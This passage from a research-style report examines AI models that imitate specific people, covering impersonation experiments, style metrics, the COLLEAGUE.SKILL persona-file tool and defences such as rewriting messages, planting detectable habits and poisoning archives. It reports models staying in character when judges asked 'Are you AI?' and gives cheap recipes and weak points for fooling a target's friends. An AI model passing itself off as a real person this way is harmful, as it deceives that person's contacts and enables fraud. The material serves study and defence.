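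Testers can also miss a leak by examining the wrong part of the product. If a system retrieves Maya's old messages but was never trained on them, its weights will pass every memorisation test, but the product may still quote her address. Tests therefore have to cover the whole system, including any archive, and be set up differently for each design. Researchers have tried only some of the combinations below.

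| Test | Shared model with user vectors | Adapter for one person | Retrieval or written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted secrets | Plant them in one user's messages, then try to recover them under other user IDs as well | Train a test copy with the same settings, and compare it with the base model | Plant them in the archive or source messages, then question the finished product |
| User inference | Compare people who were in the training data with people who were not | Use correspondents' texts, and check whether an unlabelled file points to its owner | Run it only if the network has also trained on users' messages |
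| Attribute inference | Train a classifier on the vectors of willing users | Train a classifier on many willing users' adapters | Remove the name from a description and have a language model guess attributes; try to reconstruct messages from stored embeddings |
| Linking | Match vectors made from separate sets of messages | Match adapters trained on separate sets of messages | Match descriptions from separate conversations |
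| Behavioural leakage | Send a series of ordinary requests under one user ID | Send the same series with and without the adapter | Send the same series with and without the archive or description |

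## Testing whether the model can pass for the person

A model that leaks nothing private can still fool Maya's friends, so a builder needs a separate test for impersonation. In the basic version, people who know Maya chat by text with either Maya or her model, then say which they think it was. The tester compares how often people judge the model to be Maya with how often they correctly identify Maya herself.

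Passing for a specific person is harder for a model than passing the classic Turing test, in which it only has to seem human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges who had no particular person in mind took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for a human in 73% of games.

### The IMPersona experiment

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of 12 people on 114 judges who knew them at least slightly. The judges held more than 1,000 three-minute conversations, in which the two sides took turns but could send several messages in a row. After each conversation, the judge rated the other side from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and gave a reason. Judges learned the answer before their next chat, which could have trained them, but accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round.

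Each conversation started from one of 120 topics. Some, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, tested style and needed little personal knowledge. Others, such as a favourite holiday, required facts about the person's life. Comparing the ratings for the two kinds shows whether a model fails to match the person's style or lacks information about them. The separation is imperfect, because a judge discussing pizza can bring up a meal they shared with the person.

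The researchers also removed clues that had nothing to do with the text. They matched the model's delays to the typing speed of the person it copied, used the same chat window for everyone, and balanced the order in which judges chatted with the different systems. The judges knew the purpose of the study. The researchers asked them to chat naturally but did not stop them from setting traps.

Three of the systems (OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) used only prompting, each with a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The other five used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on the person's message history. Each training example contained a conversation up to some point and the person's real next reply. The researchers left out messages from anyone who had not consented.

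Most of the systems also had a memory with three levels:

1. A language model turns past conversations into short notes about what happened.
2. It combines related notes into broader memories, such as one about a particular tournament.
3. It combines those into general themes, such as several years of competing in quizzes.

During a chat, another model reads all the themes, picks the relevant ones, reads the memories under them, and passes on at most seven of them. This memory is a readable summary of years of private messages, so it needs the same protection as a message archive.

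### The pass rates

The table gives the pass rates that Shi and colleagues report, with a 95% range worked out from their standard errors.

| Who was writing | Conversations | Pass rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5.4% | 1–10% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 12.5% | 6–19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25.0% | 17–33% |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25.4% | 17–34% |
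| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35.1% | 26–44% |
| Llama, all examples, no memory | 93 | 42.1% | 33–51% |
| Llama, all examples, simple retrieval | 48 | 40.8% | 27–54% |
| Llama, all examples, with memory | 108 | 44.4% | 35–54% |
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% | 65–76% |

For the best model and the real people, the calculation is:

44.4 ± 1.96 × 4.78 = 35.1 to 53.8

70.5 ± 1.96 × 2.70 = 65.2 to 75.8

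The ranges are well apart, so the judges could still tell the copies from the originals more often than chance would explain. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because the standard errors are calculated as if every conversation were independent, but the same 12 people and 114 judges appear in many of them.

Judges accepted the real people as genuine in 70.5% of chats, so a perfect copy would have scored about 70%. The best model got 63% of the way to that benchmark. A score of 50% has no special meaning in this design, because judges assess one chat at a time, and if they grow more suspicious, the pass rates of the model and the real person both fall.

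The three-level memory raised the pass rate by only 2.3 points over the same model without it, which could easily be chance. With the memory, the average rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics but fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on style topics. The researchers noticed that models with a memory sometimes forced remembered details into chats where they didn't belong.

The prompted models tended to sound too polished and too enthusiastic, even when they used the person's abbreviations and emojis. The fine-tuned models got the tone right more often but sometimes changed the subject abruptly. These models all date from 2024, so the low scores for prompting don't reliably predict how well a current model would do with the same sample chat.

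### Which judges and questions exposed the model

How often judges texted the person and how much experience they had with AI significantly predicted how well they spotted the models. Friends and siblings who seldom texted the person had trouble telling the difference, despite being emotionally close. A tester who recruits Maya's closest relatives without asking how often she texts them could therefore get a misleadingly high pass rate. An impersonator also has the best chance of fooling the close relatives she seldom texts.

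Judges could consistently identify the model by asking about current events. One judge, chatting about a party to watch football, asked about the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Questions about where the person was at that moment, or what was going on around them, also worked. Asking "Are you AI?" usually failed because the models stayed in character. Well-known tricks for making a chatbot drop its instructions usually failed too.

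These results are dated because a model with live search can look up last night's halftime show, and an operator can put the local weather in the prompt. Questions about shared private circumstances may still work, but only if the model can't read the answer anywhere. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. A model with such access could answer "What did I text you on your birthday?" It would have more trouble answering a question about what Jo said on the walk home if neither she nor Maya wrote it down.

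Even then, the judge has to treat a wrong answer as decisive. In one IMPersona chat, a model wrote that its first expensive purchase was a camera, which it later sold. The judge could not remember the person being interested in photography, but still rated the chat 6 out of 7 for humanness.

### How much text an imitation needs

With 500 training examples, the small fine-tuned model did as well as the best prompted one. The replies in those examples total about 10,700 tokens, or perhaps 8,000 words, which many people send in a few months. The training cost less than $5 in rented computing. Results improved with more data and were best with the full datasets, which averaged 13,000 examples per person.

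Email may take even less text. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *Panza*, asked people to rate emails that seemed to come from someone they knew. The evaluators knew that a computer had written some of them, and marked each one as credible or suspicious. Their verdicts covered 25 emails of each kind:

| Who wrote the emails | Marked suspicious |
|---|---|
| The real author | 6 of 25 (24%) |
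| Llama 3, fine-tuned on 80% of the author's emails | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned on 75 of the author's emails | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The model trained on 75 emails aroused suspicion only two more times than the real author did. But with so few emails, the true rate at which it arouses suspicion could be anywhere from about 17% to 52%, so the study can't show that the model was as convincing as the author. The task was also easier for the model than a chat, because evaluators saw finished emails and could not ask questions. Still, the untuned model did much worse under the same conditions, so the evaluators were not accepting everything.

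In another test, participants read four emails written in response to the same request and matched each to the model that wrote it. Two of the models imitated people all the participants knew. Participants recognised these two about 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and most of their mistakes were confusing one with the other.

Models trained on just 25 of a person's emails captured much of that person's style by automatic measures, reaching about 90% of the word-overlap score of models trained on everything available. Iofinova and colleagues estimate that the training takes a few hours on a graphics card costing about $1,200, and it can also be done on a free cloud service. They add that researchers may underestimate the risk because they can lawfully use only a few mailboxes, while criminals can train on stolen correspondence.

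At the other extreme, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, had more than ten years of one volunteer's messages. Their imitation improved as they added older messages, then levelled off at about eight years' worth. They measured the improvement by word overlap and did not ask the volunteer's friends. Limiting an attacker to recent messages would reduce the likeness somewhat, but a few months of mail would still be enough for a usable copy.

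### Friends and strangers as judges

Guo and colleagues asked seven friends of the volunteer and five strangers to rank six answers to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. One answer was real, and the others came from different versions of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The strangers had only a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and background.

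The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation, but the strangers ranked at least one model's answers first significantly more often than the real ones. A builder who tests a model only on strangers will therefore overestimate how well it fools friends. The strangers' results are still relevant if the model will write to people who barely know the target person, such as customers or a colleague's contacts at another firm.

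This experiment also helps explain why designs that combine adapters and retrieval copy people so well. Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. In direct comparisons, judges ranked the fine-tuned model with retrieval above the same model without retrieval 61% of the time. The experiment had only one volunteer, so the relative benefits could differ for someone with strong opinions and a plain style.

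Some larger benchmarks don't rely on people who know the target. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese social media posts, Telegram messages and lines spoken by characters in novels. A model reads someone's history and a new message, then tries to pick that person's reply from four candidates. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 averaged 71.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2%.

The models were much worse at writing a reply than at recognising one. In the writing test, another copy of GPT-5 compared the model's reply with three wrong candidates and chose the one most like the person. It chose GPT-5's replies 48.5% of the time and Claude's 47.9%. Across the tasks, models did best on word choice and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and remembering facts about the person.

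Du and colleagues also gave 50 of the social media questions to three annotators, who averaged 64%. GPT-5 got 60%, which is two fewer correct answers. It scored only 46.9% on the full social media set, so these 50 were probably easier than most. TwinVoice is useful for comparing models cheaply, but a high score doesn't show that a friend would believe the replies.

### Putting the model up against a friend

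Wellyanto and colleagues used a design closer to Turing's original game. A judge chats with two players at once, the target person and an impostor, and has to pick the real one. Because the judge must choose, a perfect impostor would win half the time, however suspicious the judge is in general.

The researchers first ran 30 rounds among groups of friends with no AI involved. Judges picked the real target in 17 of them, or 56.7%, which is not clearly better than guessing. The task was difficult because each group had to discuss an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on a skyscraper, and the researchers disqualified anyone who asked personal questions to identify the target. These friends might have done much better in an ordinary chat.

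The researchers then built a model of the paper's lead author using prompting and retrieval from an archive of 434,085 messages. The prompt also contained personality test results, a description of his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends did not know that one player was an AI.

- In 10 rounds, the model played the author and a friend tried to imitate him. Judges chose the model 7 times.
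- In 20 rounds, the author played against the model. Judges chose the model 7 times.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. The model may imitate the author more convincingly than a friend does, and still be less convincing than the author himself, but these rounds can't establish either. In the second set, the author also had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him less recognisable.

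The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the model overdid the author's habits. It opened with "Yo bruh" three times and used his "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. It also failed to push back when a judge called it incompetent. Six of the 20 participants said afterwards, when asked, that they had suspected a player might have been an AI.

The paper appeared in November 2026, but the model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Its reported failings should therefore also be treated as those of an older model until someone repeats the game with a current one.

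### Automatic measures of style

Tests with friends are slow, so researchers often use software instead. One common method is style-embedding similarity. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and its training encourages it to put texts by the same author close together, whatever their subject. The tester then calculates how far the imitation's vector, *a*, is from the vector of a genuine text, *b*:

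cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A distance of 0 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

Authorship verification decides whether the same person wrote two texts. The simplest version counts them as a match if the distance between them is below a threshold. Liu and colleagues used a different version to test RECAP. Their software compared each generated reply with two genuine ones, one by the target person from a different Reddit forum and one by a random user from the same forum. The model succeeded if its reply was closer to the target's. This choice of comparisons made it harder to succeed by matching the topic.

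Software that judges who wrote a text has little evidence to go on when the messages are short. A model's replies may therefore score almost as well as the person's real ones, even though a friend who knows the background to the conversation could spot the model immediately.

Some measures can also miss style altogether. Nicolicioiu and colleagues scored each of their email models against every other person's real emails. BLEU, which measures word overlap, was about the same whichever person the model imitated, because it mostly measured whether the email covered the right content. On MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated and genuine texts, a model scored 0.6 to 1.0 on its own target's emails and nearly 0 on anyone else's. The two measures together matched human ratings well in their studies, but neither would have done so alone.

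### Why some studies find poor imitation

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary authors. They gave each model five samples of an author's writing and a summary of what to write. One program then judged whether the imitation and the original text were by the same author. Another listed its five best guesses at who wrote the imitation, which counted as a success if the list included the person being imitated. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without the writing samples.

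| Kind of text | Judged same author, without → with samples | Author in top five, without → with samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.9% → 97.4% | 87.7% → 92.2% |
| Emails | 86.0% → 96.4% | 28.9% → 59.6% |
| Reddit posts | 53.3% → 65.9% | 19.1% → 35.6% |
| Blogs | 10.4% → 21.3% | 19.6% → 44.3% |

The first program accepted nearly all the imitation emails, but it also accepted 86% of emails from a model that had never seen the author's writing. Samples of that writing added only about 10 points. The program was probably responding to the content, since the model wrote each email from a summary of the one it was compared with. On blogs, the program rejected most imitations, while a third measure, based on countable features such as word types and punctuation, placed 83% of a subset closest to the right author. A builder could therefore make the imitation look good or bad by reporting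 only one of these measures.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Wang and colleagues did not use human judges, so their study can't show which measures a friend would agree with.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested newer models. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with especially consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a review of another kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its cosine distance from the samples was below 0.2648, the value that best separated pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors.

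| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. About 700 sentences in its reviews exactly matched the samples, while a similar comparison found only 58 exact repeats in the reviewers' own writing. Copying is also a privacy problem, because a model that imitates Maya by reusing her sentences may repeat the facts in them. Tests of style similarity should therefore also check for copied text.

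These poor scores conflict less with IMPersona than they first appear to. Both studies prompted models with a few samples, and prompted models did badly in IMPersona too. Fine-tuning brought IMPersona's pass rate to 44%, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and Ishihara tried it. Their texts were also much longer than chat messages, which gave the software more evidence. The Amazon reviews were at least 600 words long, while the replies in IMPersona's training data averaged about 20 tokens.

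The results also apply to different situations. An investigator examining a long forged document can use style software, and Gupta and Ishihara's figures suggest that a simple forgery would often fail. Jo, reading two lines on her phone, has only her memory of how Maya texts, so the tests with friends are better evidence for her case. They show that a cheap fine-tuned copy can pass in a large minority of short chats, at least among the mostly young computer science students in IMPersona.

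None of the tests with friends used a model newer than 2024. Gupta and Ishihara's results suggest that general progress up to late 2025 did not by itself make models good at copying a stranger's style from three samples. They don't show how well a 2026 model fine-tuned on a full message history would do, and a builder should assume that such a model would do better than the 2024 models did.

### Running the test on a new model

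A builder can adapt IMPersona's method as follows:

1. Agree with the target person on who may see the model's replies. Have that person or a moderator watch each chat and stop any reply that would leak something, since the test itself can expose private facts.
2. Recruit judges who know the person, and record how often each of them texts with the person. If the model will also write to strangers, test strangers as a separate group.
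3. Prepare topics that test style and topics that test personal knowledge. Add a round in which judges may ask anything they like, including about events that nobody wrote down.
4. Have each judge chat with the real person, the model and a version of the model without the person's data, in random order. The last one shows how many passes come from judges who accept almost anything.
5. Use the same chat window for all three, and match the model's delays to the person's.
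6. Ask for a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason after each chat.
7. Report the pass rates of the model and the real person side by side, with their ranges, and break them down by how often the judges text the person.
8. Repeat the test when the base model, the training data or the retrieval system changes.

Small tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. If a model fools nobody in 20 conversations, its true pass rate could still be as high as 14%. If the real person passes 70% of the time and the model 60%, the tester needs about 350 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the two-player game, the tester needs about 85 rounds to distinguish a model that wins 35% of the time from one that wins half the time.

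## Checking a portable file that describes a person

A persona skill is easier to check than an adapter or a user vector because it is ordinary text. A reviewer can open Maya's file and search for Tom's name to see whether it mentions him. But anyone else who gets the file can also read it and load it into an AI agent that will then write as Maya.

### How COLLEAGUE.SKILL writes a file

The best-known tool for making these files is COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a free program that Zhou Tianyi, an engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released in spring 2026. It produces a skill, which is a folder of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. The same folder works in several agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe the process:

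1. The builder enters an alias for the target person, adds profile details if they wish, and supplies source material. The program can import chats from Slack, WeChat and the Chinese workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, as well as email archives, PDFs and screenshots.
2. The program converts everything to text and stores it in a local folder.
3. A language model goes through the text for two purposes. One track collects working methods, such as standards, procedures and rules of thumb. The other collects manner, meaning how the person expresses themselves and deals with others.
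4. The program writes the results to two editable documents, work.md and persona.md. It then combines them in SKILL.md, the file an agent normally loads, and also makes a separate loadable version of each.

For Maya, work.md might include "check the invoice against the order before replying", and persona.md might include "turns down plans bluntly, then suggests someone else".

The split lets a firm install only a departing engineer's working methods, but it doesn't separate private information from the rest. A lesson from past work can include the name of the colleague who made the mistake, and a note on manner can reveal that Maya suggests Tom because he is single again.

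### Three versions and a correction log

The program's three presets share a file format but differ in their assumptions about sources and consent. The colleague preset uses workplace material. The public-figure preset gives priority to the person's own writings and long interviews, and checks the draft for source links and stated limitations. The relationship preset works from private chats, and Zhou and colleagues recommend that its files stay on the user's own devices, be deletable, and be shared only by choice. They warn of "non-consensual simulation", but the preset can't verify whether the other person agreed.

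A user can correct a file in plain language, for example by writing "he would not say that". If the correction concerns manner, the program saves a record with three parts: the scene, the wrong behaviour and the right one. If it concerns work, the program replaces the relevant section. The program archives the old version before either change, so the user can restore it.

The correction log and the archive can both preserve information that someone meant to remove. Suppose Maya's builder notices that the model would invite Tom and Jo to the same dinner and enters a correction saying that they have separated. The log now contains the secret, even if no source message did. If the builder later deletes the correction, the archived version still contains it until someone clears the archive.

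Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can also introduce the editor's bias and make disputed material look settled. This is a particular concern in the relationship preset, where the editor may be one of the people in a break-up.

### How colleagues and former partners were copied in China

COLLEAGUE.SKILL spread quickly, gaining nearly 15,000 stars within days on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that Zhou built the tool in under four hours. People soon offered skills supposedly extracted from Steve Jobs and the Buddha as well as from office workers. According to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), Zhou aimed to preserve a team's knowledge, but people misused the tool for "refining colleagues".

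By 28 May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars, and its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues treat these numbers as a sign of how widely the files circulate and do not claim that the files work well. The numbers exclude files that people made on their own computers and never published, which probably include most files describing private people.

At least one employer did something similar. Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) describes a gaming and media company in Shandong province that trained an AI avatar to do a former employee's job, using his chat logs, documents and decision-making habits. The World of Chinese (2026) quotes workers joking online that laid-off colleagues haven't disappeared because they are "still on the server", and that some colleagues would only make the AI worse.

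Some workers looked for ways to resist. Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that a tool called anti-distillation.skill appeared within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL going viral and drew more than 4 million views. If a company demands a knowledge document, the employee can run the document through the tool, which replaces the key insights with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the real ones in a private copy. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide which abilities, such as critical judgment, to hold back while they hand over standard procedures.

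Other people copied former partners. *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* (Zhang, 2026) describes users who upload chat logs, social media posts and photos to a platform that uses a package called Ex-partner.skill. They improve the copy by adding memories of trips, eating habits, anniversaries and past arguments. NDTV's *Why Are People in China Creating AI Clones of Their Ex-Partners* reports that some paid between $3.70 and $6.60 for help installing the package. One user felt better after saying things they had never got to say. Another said uploading the chat logs had led to a second break-up, which helped her move on.

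These accounts come from people who chose to make a copy, and the former partners don't appear in them. A former partner is in a worse position than most correspondents, because the user copies them directly and adds facts about them from memory. longform.social's *AI clones* (2026) claims that many of the original ex-partner projects disappeared from public view or were "sanitized" after regulatory pressure, but it names no regulator. Even if that is true, these changes would not remove files that users had already downloaded.

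### Whether a readable file is safer

Zhou and colleagues argue that a readable file is better than an opaque prompt or a hidden memory because people can read, revise, withhold and delete it. The argument holds for finding and removing private details. A reviewer can find a mention of Tom's separation in a text file in minutes, but can't find it by reading the 3.4 million numbers in an adapter. A builder can also delete that sentence from the file and keep the rest.

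Zhou and colleagues also list portability as an advantage, but in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see it as the danger. They point out that the file gathers details that were scattered over many conversations, so a thief no longer needs the conversations. The file also works repeatedly in any compatible agent with no further training, whereas a stolen adapter needs its matching base model. Removing names from the messages beforehand may not help much, because the language model that writes the file can infer personal traits from indirect hints.

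Being able to read and delete a file helps most while one trustworthy person holds the only copy. Once the builder has emailed it to a colleague or posted it in a gallery, deleting the original leaves the other copies intact, and recipients can remove any restrictions written into the file. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that consent, lawful use of sources and full redaction need a separate review.

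A readable file can also be wrong, and a neat layout makes its errors look well founded. In *MIMEO*, Kassis (2026) tested a quotation check in mimeo, a tool that writes skills about named experts from public web pages. The check compares each longer quotation with the saved text of its source and drops any that don't match. Over eight runs, it removed 41 of 311 extracted passages (13.2%). Without the check, 2 of 36 quotations in the output were invented, both attributed to living people. With it, none of the 34 quotations was invented, but one had the wrong source.

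Kassis calls a matching quotation "attested" rather than verified, because the match doesn't prove who spoke or whether the conclusion drawn from the words is right. The same problem arises in private chats. If Maya quotes Jo to disagree with her, a text match would find the sentence in Maya's messages, and the file could present Jo's opinion as Maya's. Kassis also calls it an unresolved defect that mimeo gives the people it describes no way to review, correct or remove their files.

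### What AntiSkillBench measures

In August 2026 Xiang and colleagues published AntiSkillBench, a set of tests for what these files reveal and how well an agent can use them to copy someone. They began with 50 invented people, each with a profile covering demographics (name, age, gender, race and birthplace), background, personality and communication style. For each person, a language model wrote 50 questions they might ask an AI assistant, then extended each question into a three-round conversation. This gave 2,500 conversations and 7,500 user messages.

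Three models turned the conversations into skills: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each used three methods:

- The direct method reads all the conversations and writes the file in one step.
- The three-stage method first lists the person's attributes, then works out rules for how they behave in different situations, and then writes the file from both.
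- The COLLEAGUE.SKILL method follows that program's track for manner. It summarises expression, decisions, relationships and boundaries, then turns the summary into a character description. The track for working methods was not part of the test.

The same model then used the finished file to answer as the person. The researchers scored the results with three measures.

**Skill Coverage** is the share of the profile that appears in the file. GPT 5.4, acting as judge, reads the file and answers yes or no to 24 questions, such as whether it reflects the person's age. If *c* is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

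Skill Coverage = (sum of *c* over all questions) / (number of questions)

Nine of the 24 questions are about communication style and five are about demographics, so the overall score depends more on style than on the facts most people think of as private.

**Field QA Accuracy** is the share of direct questions that the agent answers correctly when it has the file. Topics include the person's exact age, approximate life stage and occupation. GPT 5.4 again checks whether each answer matches the profile.

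**VocabGain** measures how far the file moves the agent's wording toward the person's. The researchers list words and phrases that the person would tend to use, then have an agent write in situations where those phrases might come up. Software counts a phrase as a hit if the text contains something close enough in meaning. The agent writes with the skill, with no information about the person, and with the full profile:

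VocabGain = (hit rate with skill − hit rate with nothing) / (hit rate with full profile − hit rate with nothing)

Suppose an agent uses 10% of Maya's phrases with no information, 25% with her skill and 30% with her full profile. These are invented numbers:

VocabGain = (25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.75, or 75%

The file gave the agent three-quarters of the improvement that the full profile would. A negative score means the agent used fewer of the phrases with the file than without it. A high score can also come from a tiny change: if the three hit rates were 10%, 11% and 12%, VocabGain would be 50%, though no reader would notice the difference. A reviewer should therefore ask for the three rates as well as the score.

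### What the files kept

The table shows Skill Coverage for the files that GPT 5.4 wrote.

| Method | Demographics | Background | Personality | Communication style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | 19.2% | 62.5% | 69.0% | 92.0% | 66.2% |
| Direct | 2.4% | 58.0% | 75.7% | 92.0% | 63.6% |
| COLLEAGUE.SKILL | 4.8% | 20.5% | 71.0% | 88.0% | 55.2% |

Communication style survived almost intact with every method, while names, ages and birthplaces mostly disappeared. The other two models also kept 86% to 91% of communication style. A reviewer who searches a file only for names and dates could find nothing and approve a detailed guide to imitating someone.

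One of the sample files describes an invented critic of television films who opens sentences with "What's interesting is..." and "The problem is...", and who accepts the first answer to a question before asking for a stricter one. The file lists her exact employer and current city as unsupported by the evidence, but it also records, with medium confidence, that she is probably in her thirties and may refer to Seattle. There can't be many television-film critics in their thirties with ties to Seattle, so the cautious wording does little to protect her.

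The low figures for demographics are only partly reassuring, because the researchers told the model that wrote the messages to hint at these details and never state them outright. They also told it to keep to the person's style throughout. Real friends use each other's names, mention birthdays and send addresses. A file made from real chats could contain far more of these facts, and perhaps less of the style, since few people write as consistently as a model instructed to.

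The agents also got more demographic questions right than the files alone would explain. With the direct method, GPT 5.4's files covered 2.4% of demographics, but the agent answered 29.4% of the demographic questions correctly. The agent could probably infer some answers, such as a person's life stage, from other details, and it may have guessed others. Xiang and colleagues don't report how an agent without the file would score, so it's unclear how much the file contributed.

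Withholding most of the messages helped only a little. In a smaller test of the three-stage method on five of the invented people, Skill Coverage was 50.0% with a tenth of the conversations (five per person), compared with 63.3% with all of them.

GPT 5.4 wrote a third of the files and graded all of them, with no human judges, and each configuration ran only once per person. In Kassis's experiments, the result depended on the judge. He asked four models which of two answers sounded more like a particular expert. Two significantly preferred answers that came from a model's stereotype of the expert, while the other two found no difference in the same texts. Skill Coverage is less open to this problem because the judge checks a file against a written profile, but it still doesn't show whether a friend would believe the agent is the person.

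### Rewriting messages, adding false details and planting a habit

Xiang and colleagues also tested three defences, all of which change the conversations before anyone makes a file from them.

In the first, software rewrites each message before it is sent. It removes personal details that the request doesn't need and puts the rest into a neutral form, such as a plain question or a short command. The second adds a false statement after each conversation. In one example, a project management student appears to correct herself and say that she works as a field service engineer on the Gulf Coast. The table gives the results on GPT 5.4.

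| Method and defence | Skill Coverage | Field QA Accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage, no defence | 66.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| Three-stage, rewriting | 51.7% | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| Three-stage, false details | 59.0% | 53.4% | 35.1% |
| Direct, no defence | 63.6% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Direct, rewriting | 51.7% | 40.6% | 9.0% |
| Direct, false details | 58.8% | 46.4% | 21.8% |
| COLLEAGUE.SKILL, no defence | 55.2% | 50.2% | 19.4% |
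| COLLEAGUE.SKILL, rewriting | 48.3% | 44.6% | 14.4% |
| COLLEAGUE.SKILL, false details | 52.6% | 48.3% | 20.9% |

Rewriting worked better, mainly because it hid communication style. VocabGain for style fell from 87.3% to 6.5% with the direct method, but only from 42.0% to 27.2% with the COLLEAGUE.SKILL method. Personality was much harder to hide, and the direct method's files still covered 70.0% of it after rewriting.

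Rewriting may be tolerable in Maya's messages to an AI assistant, where it doesn't matter if they sound impersonal, but it would remove the personality that makes her messages to Jo worth reading. False details helped less than rewriting, and a manager or an insurer who later reads the archive might believe them.

The third defence plants an odd habit in the person's messages so that they can later recognise an unauthorised copy, rather than to hide anything. In the experiment, the person adds a short remark about their mood whenever they ask the assistant to check a number, as in "Is that 12% figure right? (deadline brain today)". If an agent that imitates the person does the same, its builder probably used those messages. This differs from a text watermark, which an operator adds to a model's output.

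The researchers planted the habit either during the conversations or in an extra exchange at the end. On GPT 5.4, the results depended heavily on how the model wrote the file:

| Method | Files containing the habit (during / at end) | Times the agent showed it when asking for a check (during / at end) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | 98% / 98% | 82.6% / 52.4% |
| Direct | 100% / 96% | 46.1% / 40.4% |
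| COLLEAGUE.SKILL | 40% / 30% | 0% / 0% |

With the COLLEAGUE.SKILL method, the agent never showed the habit. Xiang and colleagues think this method treats the remarks as a sign of a careful character and drops the specific rule. Someone who can only chat with the agent would then have nothing to detect. The same method kept the habit more often on Claude Haiku 4.5, in 94% or 90% of files, but the researchers report no test of whether that agent used it.

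Seeing the habit once would be weak evidence of copying. With the three-stage method, the judge counted GPT 5.4 as showing the habit in 8.5% of cases where nobody had planted it. A person who wants good evidence would need to trigger the habit many times and compare the results with those from an ordinary agent.

### Adding messages to an archive that someone else holds

All three defences depend on the person acting before the other side has a clean copy of the conversations. Anti-Distill, which appears to be the tool that Caixin calls anti-distillation.skill, also works only on documents that employees write or edit themselves. An employer that keeps the original emails can ignore the weakened document and make its own file.

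Wang, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *CounterPersona*, a paper from September 2026 for a conference the following year, look at what someone can still do in that position. They assume that the employer already has the old messages and that the person can't change or delete them, but can send new ones that the employer will also collect. CounterPersona writes the new messages in four steps:

1. A language model reads the old messages and rates the person on 16 traits, ten of personality and six of communication style. Each rating is 0 or 1, for example 0 for blunt and 1 for courteous. The model then reverses every rating, so *o* becomes 1 − *o*.
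2. The software groups reversed traits that one sentence could naturally express together, with at most three in a group. A model has scored every possible pair from 0 to 5 for how well they fit. The software chooses the groups with the highest total of (score − 3), so a pair that scores 5 adds 2 and a pair that scores 1 subtracts 2.
3. A model writes a conversation or email in which each turn or sentence expresses one group.
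4. A model rewrites the text so that the behaviour looks like a long-standing habit and not a bad day.

The researchers tested this on ten Enron employees, with ten real emails each, and on ten invented people from a public set of conversations. To each person's archive they added two emails or one short conversation, which made up about 20% of the enlarged archive. Four programs, not including COLLEAGUE.SKILL, then made one file from the original archive and another from the enlarged one. Three language models rated how different the personas in the two files were, from 0 to 100.

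| What the researchers added | Invented people | Enron employees |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's conversation or emails | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary new messages | 23.6 | 20.1 |
| Messages from a model told to behave differently | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| CounterPersona messages | 64.2 | 43.5 |

Judging by the first three rows, a file seems to change by around 20 points when a program runs again with some extra text. CounterPersona produced a much larger change. The score was still 53.4 when the researchers chose the invented people's 16 traits at random, so much of the effect comes from adding a strong, consistent character that differs from the person's, even if it isn't the exact opposite.

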